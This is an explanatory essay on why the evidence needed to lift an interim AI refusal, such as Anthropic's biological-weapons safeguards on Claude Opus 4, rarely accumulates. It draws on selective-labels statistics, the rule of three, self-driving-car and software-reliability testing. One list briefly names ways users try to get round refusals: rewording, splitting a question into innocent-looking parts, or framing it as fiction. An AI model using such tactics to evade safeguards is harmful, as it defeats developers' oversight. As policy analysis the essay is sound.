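# Why the evidence needed to lift an AI refusal rarely accumulates

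## What an interim refusal is and what lifting one requires

A large AI model that can explain how a vaccine works may also be able to help someone make a pathogen, so developers make their models decline some requests. A refusal is any mechanism for doing this, whether the developer trains it into the model or applies it through a separate filter. Developers intend some refusals to be permanent. An interim refusal is a stopgap that withholds answers until the developer learns whether giving them would do harm.

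In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had put on any earlier model, and said it had not determined whether the model needed them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, set capability thresholds that trigger stronger protections. One threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines it as the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, make or use such weapons. Opus 4 clearly outscored its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks, and some outside red-teamers (testers who try to elicit harmful behaviour or information) told Anthropic that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested. The company could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed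 the threshold. It said it would keep evaluating the model and "may remove or adjust" the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 fell short of the threshold.

No announcement that it did so had come to light by October 2026. Nine months after the launch, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still recorded significant uncertainty about how much risk Opus 4 posed. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the model's retirement date as 15 June 2026. In September 2026 the broadcaster WDBO quoted Anthropic as saying that older models, including Opus 4, had been "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The 2025 precaution concerned novices, however, and the public record leaves open whether Opus 4 reached the threshold for them.

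### How a refusal works

The basic way to make a model refuse requests is to train it to. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes two steps that follow a model's initial training. First, the developer gives the model example requests paired with the replies it should produce. Then people or other models rank pairs of replies, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. The model learns to refuse in cases where a refusal was the preferred reply.

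A classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the main model, that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. To build the classifiers for Opus 4, Anthropic sorted uses of its models into three groups: prohibited, clearly permissible, and those that might be permissible but come close to weapons work. It generated artificial requests and answers for each group, then trained language models on them to block harmful exchanges and allow the rest. At launch, these classifiers covered only biological weapons.

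In a fallback, a less capable model answers the blocked request. Anthropic uses this arrangement in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. When a classifier detects a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Testing the product that customers use therefore measures the safeguard, and testers who hope to lift a refusal need a copy without it to learn what the underlying model can do.

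The choice of mechanism also affects how a developer can lift a refusal. Removing a trained refusal means training a different version of the model. A classifier can be turned off for some people and left on for everyone else. Anthropic used this method to exempt vetted organisations from some of its blocks, a practice known as trusted access. A classifier can also be missing from an entire platform. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the biology classifiers were absent from Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026, while roughly 50,000 people used those platforms.

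"Interim" describes the grounds for a refusal, while "blanket" means that it covers a whole subject, including requests that are probably harmless. A refusal can be either without being the other, and its breadth depends partly on how it works in practice. In 2025 Anthropic described the Opus 4 classifiers as blocking a narrow class of information and said they were not aimed at isolated, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula for sarin, but it conceded that they often blocked such facts anyway. By February 2026 Anthropic was calling its refusal lines "quite broad" on the relevant topics.

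Lifting a refusal ends it for the content it covered. Narrowing keeps the refusal but changes it to cover fewer harmless requests, as Anthropic did with the biology block on Fable 5. People confuse the two, but they require different evidence. To narrow a refusal, a developer has to show that it can tell harmless requests from harmful ones. This is hard in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* points out, for example, that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. Lifting a refusal requires evidence about whether the requests it still covers are dangerous to answer, and a developer can narrow a refusal many times without learning anything about that.

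### What the evidence has to be about

Clearance evidence is whatever a developer offers to show that it can lift a refusal safely. It may concern what the model can do, how much that adds to the tools people already have, or how much harm would follow given who would use the model. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) draws similar distinctions between answering multiple-choice questions about virology, helping with a written plan to acquire a weapon, and helping someone at a laboratory bench.

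Capability is the easiest to test, but the result is conclusive only if the model fails. If a model really cannot do the dangerous task, it adds nothing to other tools, and letting it try does no harm. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 under its baseline safeguards because Sonnet's results were weaker and fell far below the thresholds of concern. A model that passes the tests may be very dangerous or hardly dangerous at all, since a high score on a virology quiz, for example, is compatible with either.

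The next step is to assess such a model's uplift, which is how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with the model than with the other tools available. In Anthropic's trial of Opus 4, people with the model scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. That is below the company's threshold of 2.8, but the margin of error extends above 2.8.

Uplift also depends on what counts as "other tools". Anthropic's February 2026 report distinguishes the marginal risk of the company's systems, beyond the risk from other developers' systems, from the absolute risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The difference matters when deciding whether to lift a refusal. Suppose five companies have equally capable models and four of them answer freely. The fifth can truthfully say that its own refusal prevents almost nothing. But each of the other four could have said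 the same if the rest were already answering freely, so this reasoning would lead all five to answer freely, an outcome that none of them would have approved as a whole.

The refusal exists to prevent real harm, which is the hardest of these things to get evidence about. In the same report, Anthropic explained why its test results do not translate into an estimate of that harm. The company does not know enough about the skills and characteristics of would-be attackers, experts disagree about tacit knowledge (the practical know-how that turns theory into a working procedure), and the tests have to use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Anthropic expects a serious biological project to take months and dozens of exchanges with the model, and nobody can run such a project to see the result.

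### How sure a developer has to be

A developer cannot be certain that lifting a refusal is safe, so it needs a rule for deciding under uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability that the refusal is necessary, meaning that lifting it would be harmful. The developer can make two mistakes: it can lift a necessary refusal after wrongly declaring it safe to lift (a false clearance), or it can keep an unnecessary refusal, which blocks legitimate requests from scientists, students and security staff. The loss ratio, *L*, is the harm from a false clearance divided by the harm from an unnecessary refusal, both measured over the same period.

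Set the cost of the unnecessary refusal at 1. Lifting then has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and keeping has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Lifting is the better choice when the first is no larger than the second, which rearranges to

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \le \frac{1}{L}$$

The left-hand side is the odds that lifting the refusal is harmful, so the rule is to lift it when those odds are at most 1 to *L*.

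In an invented example, a developer puts the odds that its refusal is necessary at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. It judges a false clearance to be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, so *L* = 100. Under the rule, the developer can lift the refusal only if the odds are 1 to 100 or lower, a probability of just under 1 percent, so the evidence has to cut the odds by a factor of 25. Without that evidence, lifting the refusal has an expected loss of 20 and keeping it has an expected loss of 0.8, so the developer rationally keeps a refusal that it believes is probably unnecessary.

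By Bayes' theorem, the new odds of harm equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if lifting is harmful divided by its probability if lifting is safe. To reduce the odds by a factor of 25, the developer therefore needs a result at least 25 times as probable if lifting is safe as if it is harmful. If a model always passes a test when lifting is safe, a pass is enough only if the model would pass in no more than 4 percent of the cases in which lifting is harmful. If it passes in only half of the safe cases, that limit drops to 2 percent.

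None of these numbers is an estimate for any real model, and the answer changes a good deal with them. The same developer needs a factor of 2.5 at *L* = 10 and 250 at *L* = 1,000. People who disagree about lifting a refusal may agree on every experimental result and differ only about *L*. One reason to set *L* higher for weapons information is that a developer can lift a wrongly kept refusal next month, but it cannot recall instructions that a model has already given out.

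The rule uses the odds of harm, so the earlier question about harm is the one that counts in the end. A developer that tests only capability still has to argue from the test score to harm, and any doubt in that argument weakens the likelihood ratio.

### Showing danger and showing safety

An institution can permit answers until someone shows that they are dangerous, or it can reverse the burden of proof and withhold them until someone shows that they are safe. Both rules lead to the same result when the evidence is conclusive, but when it is weak, answers remain permitted or withheld as they were at the start.

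Anthropic's 2025 policy required safety to be shown. The stricter standard applied to models that had reached a threshold and to any model that Anthropic had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below one. Uncertainty was therefore enough to impose a refusal and to keep it in place.

Uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a threshold turned out to be usual. Anthropic (2026) admitted when it rewrote the policy in February 2026 that the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In some cases a model had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company remained substantially uncertain whether the model had crossed it. It wrote that the science of evaluation was not developed enough to settle such cases. In biology, its example of this "zone of ambiguity", its models now passed most of the quick and easy tests. The company could therefore no longer argue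 strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but the test results were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high.

Anthropic's admission is useful because it describes evidence too uncertain to establish either safety or danger. The company kept its safeguards on because lifting them required evidence of safety. Governments and rival developers would want evidence of danger before they acted, so the same uncertainty made what Anthropic called a weak case for joint action.

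In the invented example, an ambiguous result is about as probable in the harmful case as in the safe one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A developer could collect such results for years while the odds stay near 1 to 4 and the refusal remains in place, even though nobody has found any new sign of danger.

The difficulty also arises outside biology. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed a different threshold, the ability to automate AI research, and that doing so took judgments "more subjective than we would like".

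Meanwhile, Anthropic extended the precaution to more models. In September 2025 it was applying the biology classifiers only to the Opus 4 family. By February 2026 it listed four newer models under the stricter safeguards, because it gave the same protection to any model with general capabilities similar to or greater than Opus 4's. It compared models using automated tests and reserved the more expensive uplift trials for models behind the frontier whose status was in doubt. For Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, it reported the trial result from Opus 4. This is a sensible way to ration expensive experiments, but it also means that the models under the refusal were the least likely to undergo the kind of trial that might have cleared them. In September 2026 Anthropic again held a judgment about biological capabilities "with some uncertainty", this time for Claude Fable 5.1, and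 kept the previous model's safeguards.

Better studies take longer, so their results may not apply to the newest models. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial but reported that the results remained ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Opus 4, for example, was in service for about thirteen months.

One response would be to require less evidence. The blogger thezvi partly agrees in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary of August 2026, arguing that a developer that can never loosen its rules has to avoid making them strict. But he wants the bar for loosening to be much higher than it is, especially when a rule is inconvenient for a pending release. Anthropic's announcement of May 2025 named the threshold that Opus 4 would have to fall below, but did not set a date for deciding or say how strong the evidence would have to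 be.

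## How a refusal hides the harm it prevents

A working refusal prevents the events that would supply the missing evidence, so waiting does not produce it. Suppose a user asks a model how to grow a particular bacterium, and a classifier blocks the request. The model writes no answer, so whatever the user would have done with one, whether finishing a thesis or poisoning a reservoir, does not happen. The developer has only the text of the request, the time it arrived and a note that the classifier blocked it.

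The developer in the invented example put the odds that its refusal was necessary at 1 to 4, and had to cut them by a factor of 25 before lifting it. Consider what it learns when it blocks a request and no harm follows. If lifting the refusal would be harmful, the probability of seeing no harm from a blocked request is 1, since there is no answer to cause any. If lifting would be safe, the probability is also 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and after *n* blocked requests the odds are

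$$\frac{1}{4} \times 1^n = \frac{1}{4}$$

If the odds that lifting the refusal is harmful start at 1 to 4, they are still 1 to 4 after a million blocked requests or ten years of them. Each request answered without a harmful result lowers the odds slightly. Such a result is slightly more likely if lifting is safe, because some answers would lead to harm if it weren't.

After a year without an attack, supporters of a refusal may credit it with preventing one, while critics may conclude that it was unnecessary. Both explanations predict a year without attacks, so such a year is not evidence for one over the other.

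### Loans, bail and apples

Lenders and courts have long had this problem, which statisticians call selective labels. A label is the recorded outcome of a case. Wei (2020) explains in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* that a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant stays out of trouble before trial only if it grants bail.

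Collecting more cases does not help. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, point out that a prediction rule's error rate on accepted cases can differ from its error rate on all cases, however large the sample grows. The standard corrections require every kind of case to have some chance of acceptance. Courts come close to meeting this requirement because judges differ. A lenient judge may release defendants whom a strict judge would detain, and those releases show how similar defendants behave. A classifier that blocks all requests of some kind, for every user, does not meet the requirement because those requests have no chance of acceptance.

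Learning theorists call this problem apple tasting, after *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992). The paper studies a learner that accepts or rejects each item in a series, gets feedback only on the items it accepts, and tries to make as few mistakes as possible.

This one-sided feedback differs from ordinary trial and error, in which a learner sees the result of whatever it does. Bechavod and Roth (2022) note in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* that accepting a case reveals the result of both choices. For example, a bank that sees a borrower default knows that the loan lost money and that declining it would have been right. Rejecting a case reveals neither result, although the learner is still worse off if the rejection was a mistake.

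Learning is still possible under these conditions. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives a method for problems in which one of the candidate rules is always right. Its mistakes grow roughly with the square root of the number of items, so the share of mistakes shrinks towards zero. But the learner has to taste, which means accepting some items it doubts. If it rejected them all, it would get no feedback on them and could go on making the same mistake forever. The theory also counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally, which is a loss ratio of 1. At a ratio of 100, wrong acceptances made while tasting would add far more to the total loss.

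### Why mistaken avoidance lasts

Someone who burns a hand on a hot stove may avoid cold stoves too, and so never learn that they are safe. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They offered it as another explanation for behaviour that people usually attribute to risk aversion or resistance to change.

The effect arises because a learner who overrates something goes back to it and is disappointed, while one who underrates it stays away and doesn't discover the error. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024), Denrell extends the theory to learners who merely choose the disfavoured option less often. In one of the paper's examples, online shoppers avoid a badly reviewed product, so few new buyers can correct an unfair review.

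Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, studied the asymmetry with a computer game. In their first experiment, 88 students had to survive in a world of beans that differed in shape and number of speckles. Each student began with 100 units of energy and lost one per turn. On each turn, the student saw a bean and decided whether to eat it. A good bean gave 10 units and a bad bean took 10 away, but the student saw the effect only after eating. The game presented 36 beans three times each. In a test afterwards, where guessing would have scored 50 percent, the students correctly classified 77 percent of the bad beans but only 61 percent of the good ones.

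The gap between good and bad beans came from missing feedback rather than from losses being easier to remember than gains. Half of the 208 students in the second experiment saw what each rejected bean would have done, and the gap disappeared for them but remained for the others. The experimenters could supply this feedback because they had set every bean's value. Nobody has a comparable list of outcomes for refused requests, although a developer can have specialists grade answers that it never releases.

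An interim refusal usually starts with a warning rather than a bad experience, and Fazio and colleagues tested that case too. They gave 75 students advice, supposedly from successful earlier players, that round beans with few speckles were good or that they were bad, and for some students the advice was false. Those who wrongly believed the beans were good ate them, lost energy, and by the fourth encounter were avoiding them as often as students with a correct warning. Students who wrongly believed the beans were bad kept avoiding them at about the same rate through all 15 encounters, and did much worse than every other group when tested on those beans. A minority ate the beans despite the false warning, so they could discover that the beans were good.

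The stakes also mattered. In a version with 137 students, some gained 10 points for a good bean and lost 2 for a bad one, while others gained 2 and lost 10. The first group accepted 73 percent of the beans and the second 63 percent, and the second group's knowledge was more lopsided. A high loss ratio would affect a developer in the same way, because the more the developer fears a false clearance, the fewer cases it tries and the longer an unfounded fear can last.

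Students in the game saw the effect of a bean at once, but harm from a model's answer might take months to appear, and investigators might never trace it to the model. Lifting a refusal therefore makes feedback possible, but that feedback may be slow or unclear.

### When it is rational to stop looking

The students with the false warning were wrong about the beans. But a decision-maker can be right to stop accepting cases even if it knows it will then learn nothing more, and Wei worked out the conditions under which this is true.

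In Wei's model, applicants arrive one at a time, all with the same unknown chance of success. Accepting an applicant who succeeds earns 1 − *c*, accepting one who fails loses *c*, and rejecting earns nothing. With *c* = 0.8, a failure loses four times what a success earns. The decision-maker's belief about the chance of success depends on how many applicants it has accepted and how many of them succeeded, so the belief changes only after an acceptance.

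The best policy depends on how much the decision-maker values future rewards. If it discounts them, it should accept applicants for as long as the expected value of continuing is positive, then stop for good. After that, its belief stays the same because it sees no further outcomes. If it instead cares about its average reward over an endless future, without discounting, it should always keep some chance of accepting, however poor the results so far, because the losses from learning are negligible compared with the benefit of better decisions later. This result does not determine how large that chance should be.

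The invented developer can show the effect of discounting. Assume, generously, that lifting the refusal for one month would settle whether it was necessary, and that the developer would restore it if so. With the earlier figures, that month has an expected cost of 20, and keeping the refusal costs 0.8 a month, forever. If the developer values each month at 95 percent of the month before, or alternatively at 99 percent, the total cost of keeping it is

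$$\frac{0.8}{1-0.95} = 16 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{0.8}{1-0.99} = 80$$

At 95 percent the developer should keep the refusal and never test it, but at 99 percent it should run the trial. Two developers with the same beliefs about the danger can therefore disagree about whether to look for more evidence only because one is more patient.

Wei also found that, under discounting, the best policy is most lenient at the start, when another outcome is most informative, and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. But a decision-maker whose initial belief is pessimistic enough rejects every applicant and never sees an outcome. An interim refusal adopted before release is in much the same position.

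The undiscounted result does not justify answering the occasional weapons request, because it depends on later gains being able to outweigh losses, and no later gain can outweigh a mass killing. The assumptions behind the one-month trial are also too favourable, since a rare harm may not appear within a month and the developer cannot take back the answers it gave. The result is more persuasive where the worst outcome is limited, or where a developer can restrict a small release to people it has checked.

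### Training only on accepted cases

In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that when a decision-maker keeps retraining its model on the outcomes it has seen, the model can get as bad as the set of possible models allows.

Their proof uses a small example, which is easiest to follow as a story about a bank. Ninety percent of loan applicants belong to one group and ten percent to another, and all of them would repay. The bank's model has a single adjustable number, which cannot go below zero. At any value above zero, the bank accepts the small group and rejects the large one. With full information, retraining would set the number to zero, and the bank would accept everyone. But the bank sees repayments only from the small group, all of whom repay, so retraining raises the number to its maximum. The bank ends up with a perfect lending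 record and the highest possible confidence in a rule that wrongly rejects 90 percent of applicants.

The bank still knows some things about the people it rejected, such as their income and credit history. Valdrighi and colleagues use this information to set upper and lower limits on each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, assuming that similar applicants have similar chances. In a simulated lending market, their method came closer to the model trained on every outcome than the alternatives they tried did. The limits for rejected applicants narrowed to averages of about 16 and 24 percent.

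To set the limits, however, the bank must know how sharply the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants, and it cannot learn this from accepted cases alone. In the main experiments, the researchers assumed they knew this figure. In another test, they estimated it from a small set of applicants accepted at random, which means making some loans that the policy would have refused.

An AI developer might reason in the same way from the biology questions its model answers to the similar ones it blocks. But two questions can look alike and differ greatly in danger. Developers try to have the model start refusing where they think the danger rises sharply, so assuming that the danger rises gradually assumes much of what is in dispute.

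Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 4 avoided the bank's problem because their artificial training examples included prohibited requests. But Anthropic sorted those examples by content rather than by observed harm. Training on them can help a classifier reproduce the developer's categories more accurately, but it cannot show whether answering the prohibited requests would have hurt anyone.

### What the developer can still see

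A refusal removes outcomes, but it leaves other traces. Depending on what data it keeps, a developer may have:

- The number of requests it blocks. This is a rough measure of demand for the subject. It can differ from the number the developer would get without the refusal, because people who expect a refusal may stop asking or go to another model.
- The text of blocked requests, often with the rest of the conversation and the account's history. Reviewers can see what the user wanted to know and sometimes what the user said it was for.
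- Complaints and appeals. These show who is losing useful help and what kind of work the refusal interrupts.
- Attempts to get round the refusal, such as rewording a question, dividing it into innocent-looking parts or presenting it as fiction. Repeated attempts show persistence. A successful attempt produces an answer and may therefore have consequences, but a developer that missed the attempt will not know to look for them.

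How complete the records of refusals are depends partly on what blocks the request. A classifier can log each block as it happens, but when the main model declines by itself, the developer has to search for the refusal among millions of replies.

Harmless requests that get blocked are easier to identify than the lending comparison suggests. A rejected borrower cannot prove that she would have repaid, but a biologist whose question about captopril was blocked can often show that it was harmless by pointing to a textbook or explaining the experiment. She also has a reason to complain, since she has lost an afternoon's work and knows why.

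When an AI correctly refuses a dangerous request, the benefit is that an attack doesn't happen. The would-be attacker is unlikely to report that the refusal spoiled the plan. Even a confession would leave doubt about whether the answer would have worked, or whether the attacker would have found the same information elsewhere. A developer can therefore have a long list of confirmed wrongful refusals and no confirmed case of a prevented attack, whether or not the refusal is necessary.

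Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 blocked requests and find that 950 were plainly harmless. This is strong evidence that the classifier catches too much, and it supports narrowing the refusal. It also shows that the refusal burdens legitimate users more than the developer may have thought, which lowers the loss ratio. But it doesn't support lifting the refusal, because the reviewers have learned nothing about what would have happened if the model had answered the other 50 requests, the ones the refusal exists for.

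### What a request reveals about intent

A developer that blocks a request does not observe what an answer would have led to. Pointing this out may seem pedantic when a user has asked how to release a pathogen in a railway station. The request itself may well justify closing the account or calling the police, but neither step requires proof that the answer would have worked.

The wording of the requests can also change the odds, because it is separate evidence from the absence of harm after a refusal, which has a likelihood ratio of 1. Openly malicious requests suggest that some of the model's users are dangerous. If the developer judges that the requests it sees are twice as probable when lifting the refusal is harmful as when it is safe, its odds that lifting is harmful rise from 1:4 to 1:2.

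Evidence about users' intent raises the estimated odds of harm more easily than it lowers them. A log with no malicious requests is only mildly reassuring, because a careful attacker would disguise the question or ask a model that answers freely. Evidence about intent can therefore help a developer justify keeping a refusal, but it is weak evidence for lifting one.

An openly malicious request leads to harm only if the user means it, the answer provides real uplift, and the user carries out the plan. Testers, novelists and bored teenagers can all write the same words without meaning them. A refusal stops this sequence before there is an answer to check, so no one can tell from the log whether the later steps would have succeeded. Even proof that the user meant well would not establish that the refusal prevented no harm, since a well-meaning researcher can have an accident or publish something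 that another person misuses.

Chen and colleagues describe earlier work that fills in missing outcomes by assuming a case would have turned out badly if several decision-makers consistently reject it. This may be reasonable for loan officers who have each seen many borrowers default, but it would be circular for AI refusals adopted as a precaution. If five developers block the same question because each fears what might follow, their agreement is evidence only that they share the fear, since none of them has seen what happens when a model answers.

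## Why a record with no harm proves little about rare harm

If the developer answers some of the requests it used to refuse and nothing bad happens, that is evidence about the risk of answering, unlike the absence of harm after a refusal, but it may be very weak. No number of harmless answers can prove that harm is impossible, because the next answer might be harmful. They can only put an upper limit on how often harm occurs, so their practical value depends on how low that limit is.

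### The rule of three

Let *h* be the harm rate, meaning the chance that answering one request of the refused kind leads to harm. The developer answers *n* such requests and would notice any harm that followed. If the cases are independent of one another, the probability that none of them leads to harm is

$$(1-h)^n$$

When *h* is too high to accept, a developer that would lift the refusal after a clean record has this same probability of lifting it wrongly.

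To get a ceiling from a clean record, look for the harm rate at which such a record would turn up only 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *h*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *h*, ln(1 − *h*) is very nearly −*h*, so

$$h \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Winkler, Smith and Fryback revisit its main example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom reacted. Under the rule, the 95 percent upper limit on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8 percent, twelve times the known risk of the old agent.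 Even with the old agent, there would be no serious reactions among 167 patients 78 percent of the time.

The "95 percent" describes how reliable the method is over many uses. The chance that this particular agent is below the ceiling may be different, because it depends on what else people know about the agent.

As keyhole surgery boomed, some surgeons reported series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to anyone reading such a report. After 100 operations without complications, a surgeon can claim only that the complication rate is below about 3 percent.

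### What a clean record does to the odds

The developer in the invented example started with odds of 1 to 4 that its refusal was necessary and had to cut them by a factor of 25. Suppose that "harmful" means a harm rate of *h* and "safe" means a rate of zero. A safe model always produces a clean record, so the likelihood ratio of a clean record is simply (1 − *h*)ⁿ. To bring it down to 1/25, the developer needs

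$$n \approx \frac{\ln 25}{h} \approx \frac{3.2}{h}$$

At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, that comes to about 32,000 clean trials. A thousand would move the odds only from 1:4 to about 1:4.4. At a rate of 1 in 10 million, the developer needs 32 million clean trials.

A harm rate of zero is a strict definition of safety, though. People can misuse even a textbook, so a developer might reasonably call a model safe if its harm rate is low. If the safe rate is half the harmful one, a clean record does less to distinguish a safe model from a harmful one, and the number of harmless cases needed doubles. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same formula to judge tests of AI models.

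| Harmful rate | Chance of a clean record in 10,000 trials at that rate | Clean trials needed if the safe rate is zero | Clean trials needed if the safe rate is half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | under 0.01% | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 32,000 | 64,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 320,000 | 640,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 32 million | 64 million |

The last column has a further problem. A model that causes harm at a safe rate of 1 in 20,000 trials would get through 64,000 trials without harm only about 4 percent of the time. A developer that insisted on a clean record of that length would almost never lift the refusal, even if lifting it were safe. It would instead have to compare the number of harms with the number it expected, which usually takes even more trials.

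All of these figures also depend on the developer noticing the harm. If it would trace only one harm in ten back to the model, it needs ten times as many trials. A thousand nearly identical questions from one chemistry class are not a thousand independent trials, and a clean record among students is weak evidence of what an attacker would do.

### Why severe harms are the hardest to clear

Raising the loss ratio from 100 to 1,000 raises the required factor from 25 to 250 and the number of clean trials needed from 3.2/*h* to 5.5/*h*. This increase is manageable on its own, since at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 it adds about 2,300 trials.

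At 1 in 10 million, however, it adds 23 million, and the worst harms tend to be the rare ones. Severity also lowers the rate a developer can accept. A developer that tolerates an expected loss of one cent per answer can accept one case in a million answers if the harm costs $10,000, but only one in a trillion if it costs $10 billion. Cutting the odds of that lower rate by a factor of 25 would take a clean record of 3.2 trillion answers.

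A worse problem with learning from real answers is that the developer must risk the harm to get the evidence. When the safe rate is zero, a clean record cuts the odds that the model is harmful by a factor of 25 only because a harmful model would have had a 96 percent chance of causing harm during the trial. This holds at any harm rate, since a rarer harm requires a longer trial. The risk may be acceptable if the harm is a bad tax return, but no responsible developer would run a trial that had a 96 percent chance of causing an epidemic if its fears were correct. It has to use harmless stand-ins instead, and then argue that they resemble the real thing.

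### Finding no difference

After a finding of "no increase in harm", the trial may have been large enough to rule out any increase worth worrying about, or too small to detect one. People can easily confuse the two, as the contrast agent shows. Nobody in the sample of 167 reacted, so there was no sign that the new agent was worse than the old one, but it could have been several times as dangerous and still produced that result.

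To show that a difference is small, an investigator first has to choose a margin, the largest acceptable increase, and then show that the ceiling lies below it. If doctors would accept a serious reaction rate of up to 3 in 1,000, twice the old agent's, the rule of three means they would need 1,000 patients without a serious reaction. If they required a rate no higher than the old agent's, they would need 2,000. Drug studies can enroll that many patients, but 167 are too few to support either claim.

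Choosing the margin means deciding how much harm is acceptable, which more data cannot settle. Uplift trials also need a margin, and an investigator who chooses it after seeing the results can make almost any trial look reassuring.

### Self-driving cars

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far these cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

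Google's cars had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a fatal crash. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would cover that distance without a death more than 98 percent of the time, so no one could tell from this record whether Google's cars were more or less deadly than ordinary drivers.

Demonstrating safety also takes the fewest miles when the record is perfect. If self-driving cars did kill people, but 20 percent less often than human drivers, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement would take about 11 billion miles, or more than 500 years for the same fleet. With 5 billion miles, the test would miss the improvement half the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles.

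More common harms are much easier to measure. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and the fleet would need 3.9 million injury-free miles, about two months' driving, to show that its rate is no higher. Similarly, a developer could plausibly use a clean record to justify lifting a refusal that guards against frequent, minor harm, but the refusals that matter most guard against severe harms that are roughly as rare as fatal crashes, or far rarer.

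Kalra and Paddock suggested supplementing road testing with methods such as simulation, accelerated tests and staged driving scenarios. They also wanted pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers shared the liability, and regulation that would generate new knowledge and change in response to it. Fewer test miles might be enough if the public agreed to accept cars slightly worse than human drivers and the cars were actually expected to be better. They thought some uncertainty would remain when the cars went on sale, even with these measures.

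Some of these ideas carry over to AI, but car makers have an easier task. A fatal crash happens in one place, police investigate it, and engineers can replay what the car did. The months between a model's answer and an attack are much harder to simulate or reconstruct.

### Software that must almost never fail

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses an even stricter target from aviation, which requires certain equipment in civil aircraft to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is less extreme than it sounds.

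Their analysis assumes an observer with no prior opinion about how often the software fails. After it has run for some time without failure, the observer should give it an even chance of running that long again without failure. To give it even odds of running for a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see it run that long without failure, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine. Running many copies shortens the wait, but someone still has to pay for a billion machine-hours.

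Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system, total testing time grew more than elevenfold while the average time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failure before they can trust the repaired program. AI developers have this problem on a larger scale because they replace the whole model. The old model's clean record is evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two are alike.

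Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to prove such extreme reliability in advance, so they advised avoiding the need for it. Designers can keep the critical part simple and separate, and add independent safety mechanisms so that no single program has to be nearly perfect. British nuclear guidance took this approach by telling assessors never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. An AI developer could similarly reduce the harm a wrong answer could do, for example through checks on orders for dangerous biological materials. The developer could then lift a refusal on weaker evidence about the model.

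*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) maintains that the basic message of its authors' earlier work still holds. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests practical, but there was still doubt about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program checking the results could recognise a failure. An AI developer that runs ten million automated tests has the same doubt about whether the system grading them can recognise a failure. The paper also denies that the earlier work set a fixed limit on what anyone could prove, since the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

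In 2011 they gave more weight to evidence about whether a system is entirely free of a fault. A proof that a program cannot enter a dangerous state, for example, does not require counting runs. The closest equivalent for an AI model is strong evidence that it cannot do the dangerous task, which could justify lifting a refusal without millions of trials.

### Can prior knowledge replace trials?

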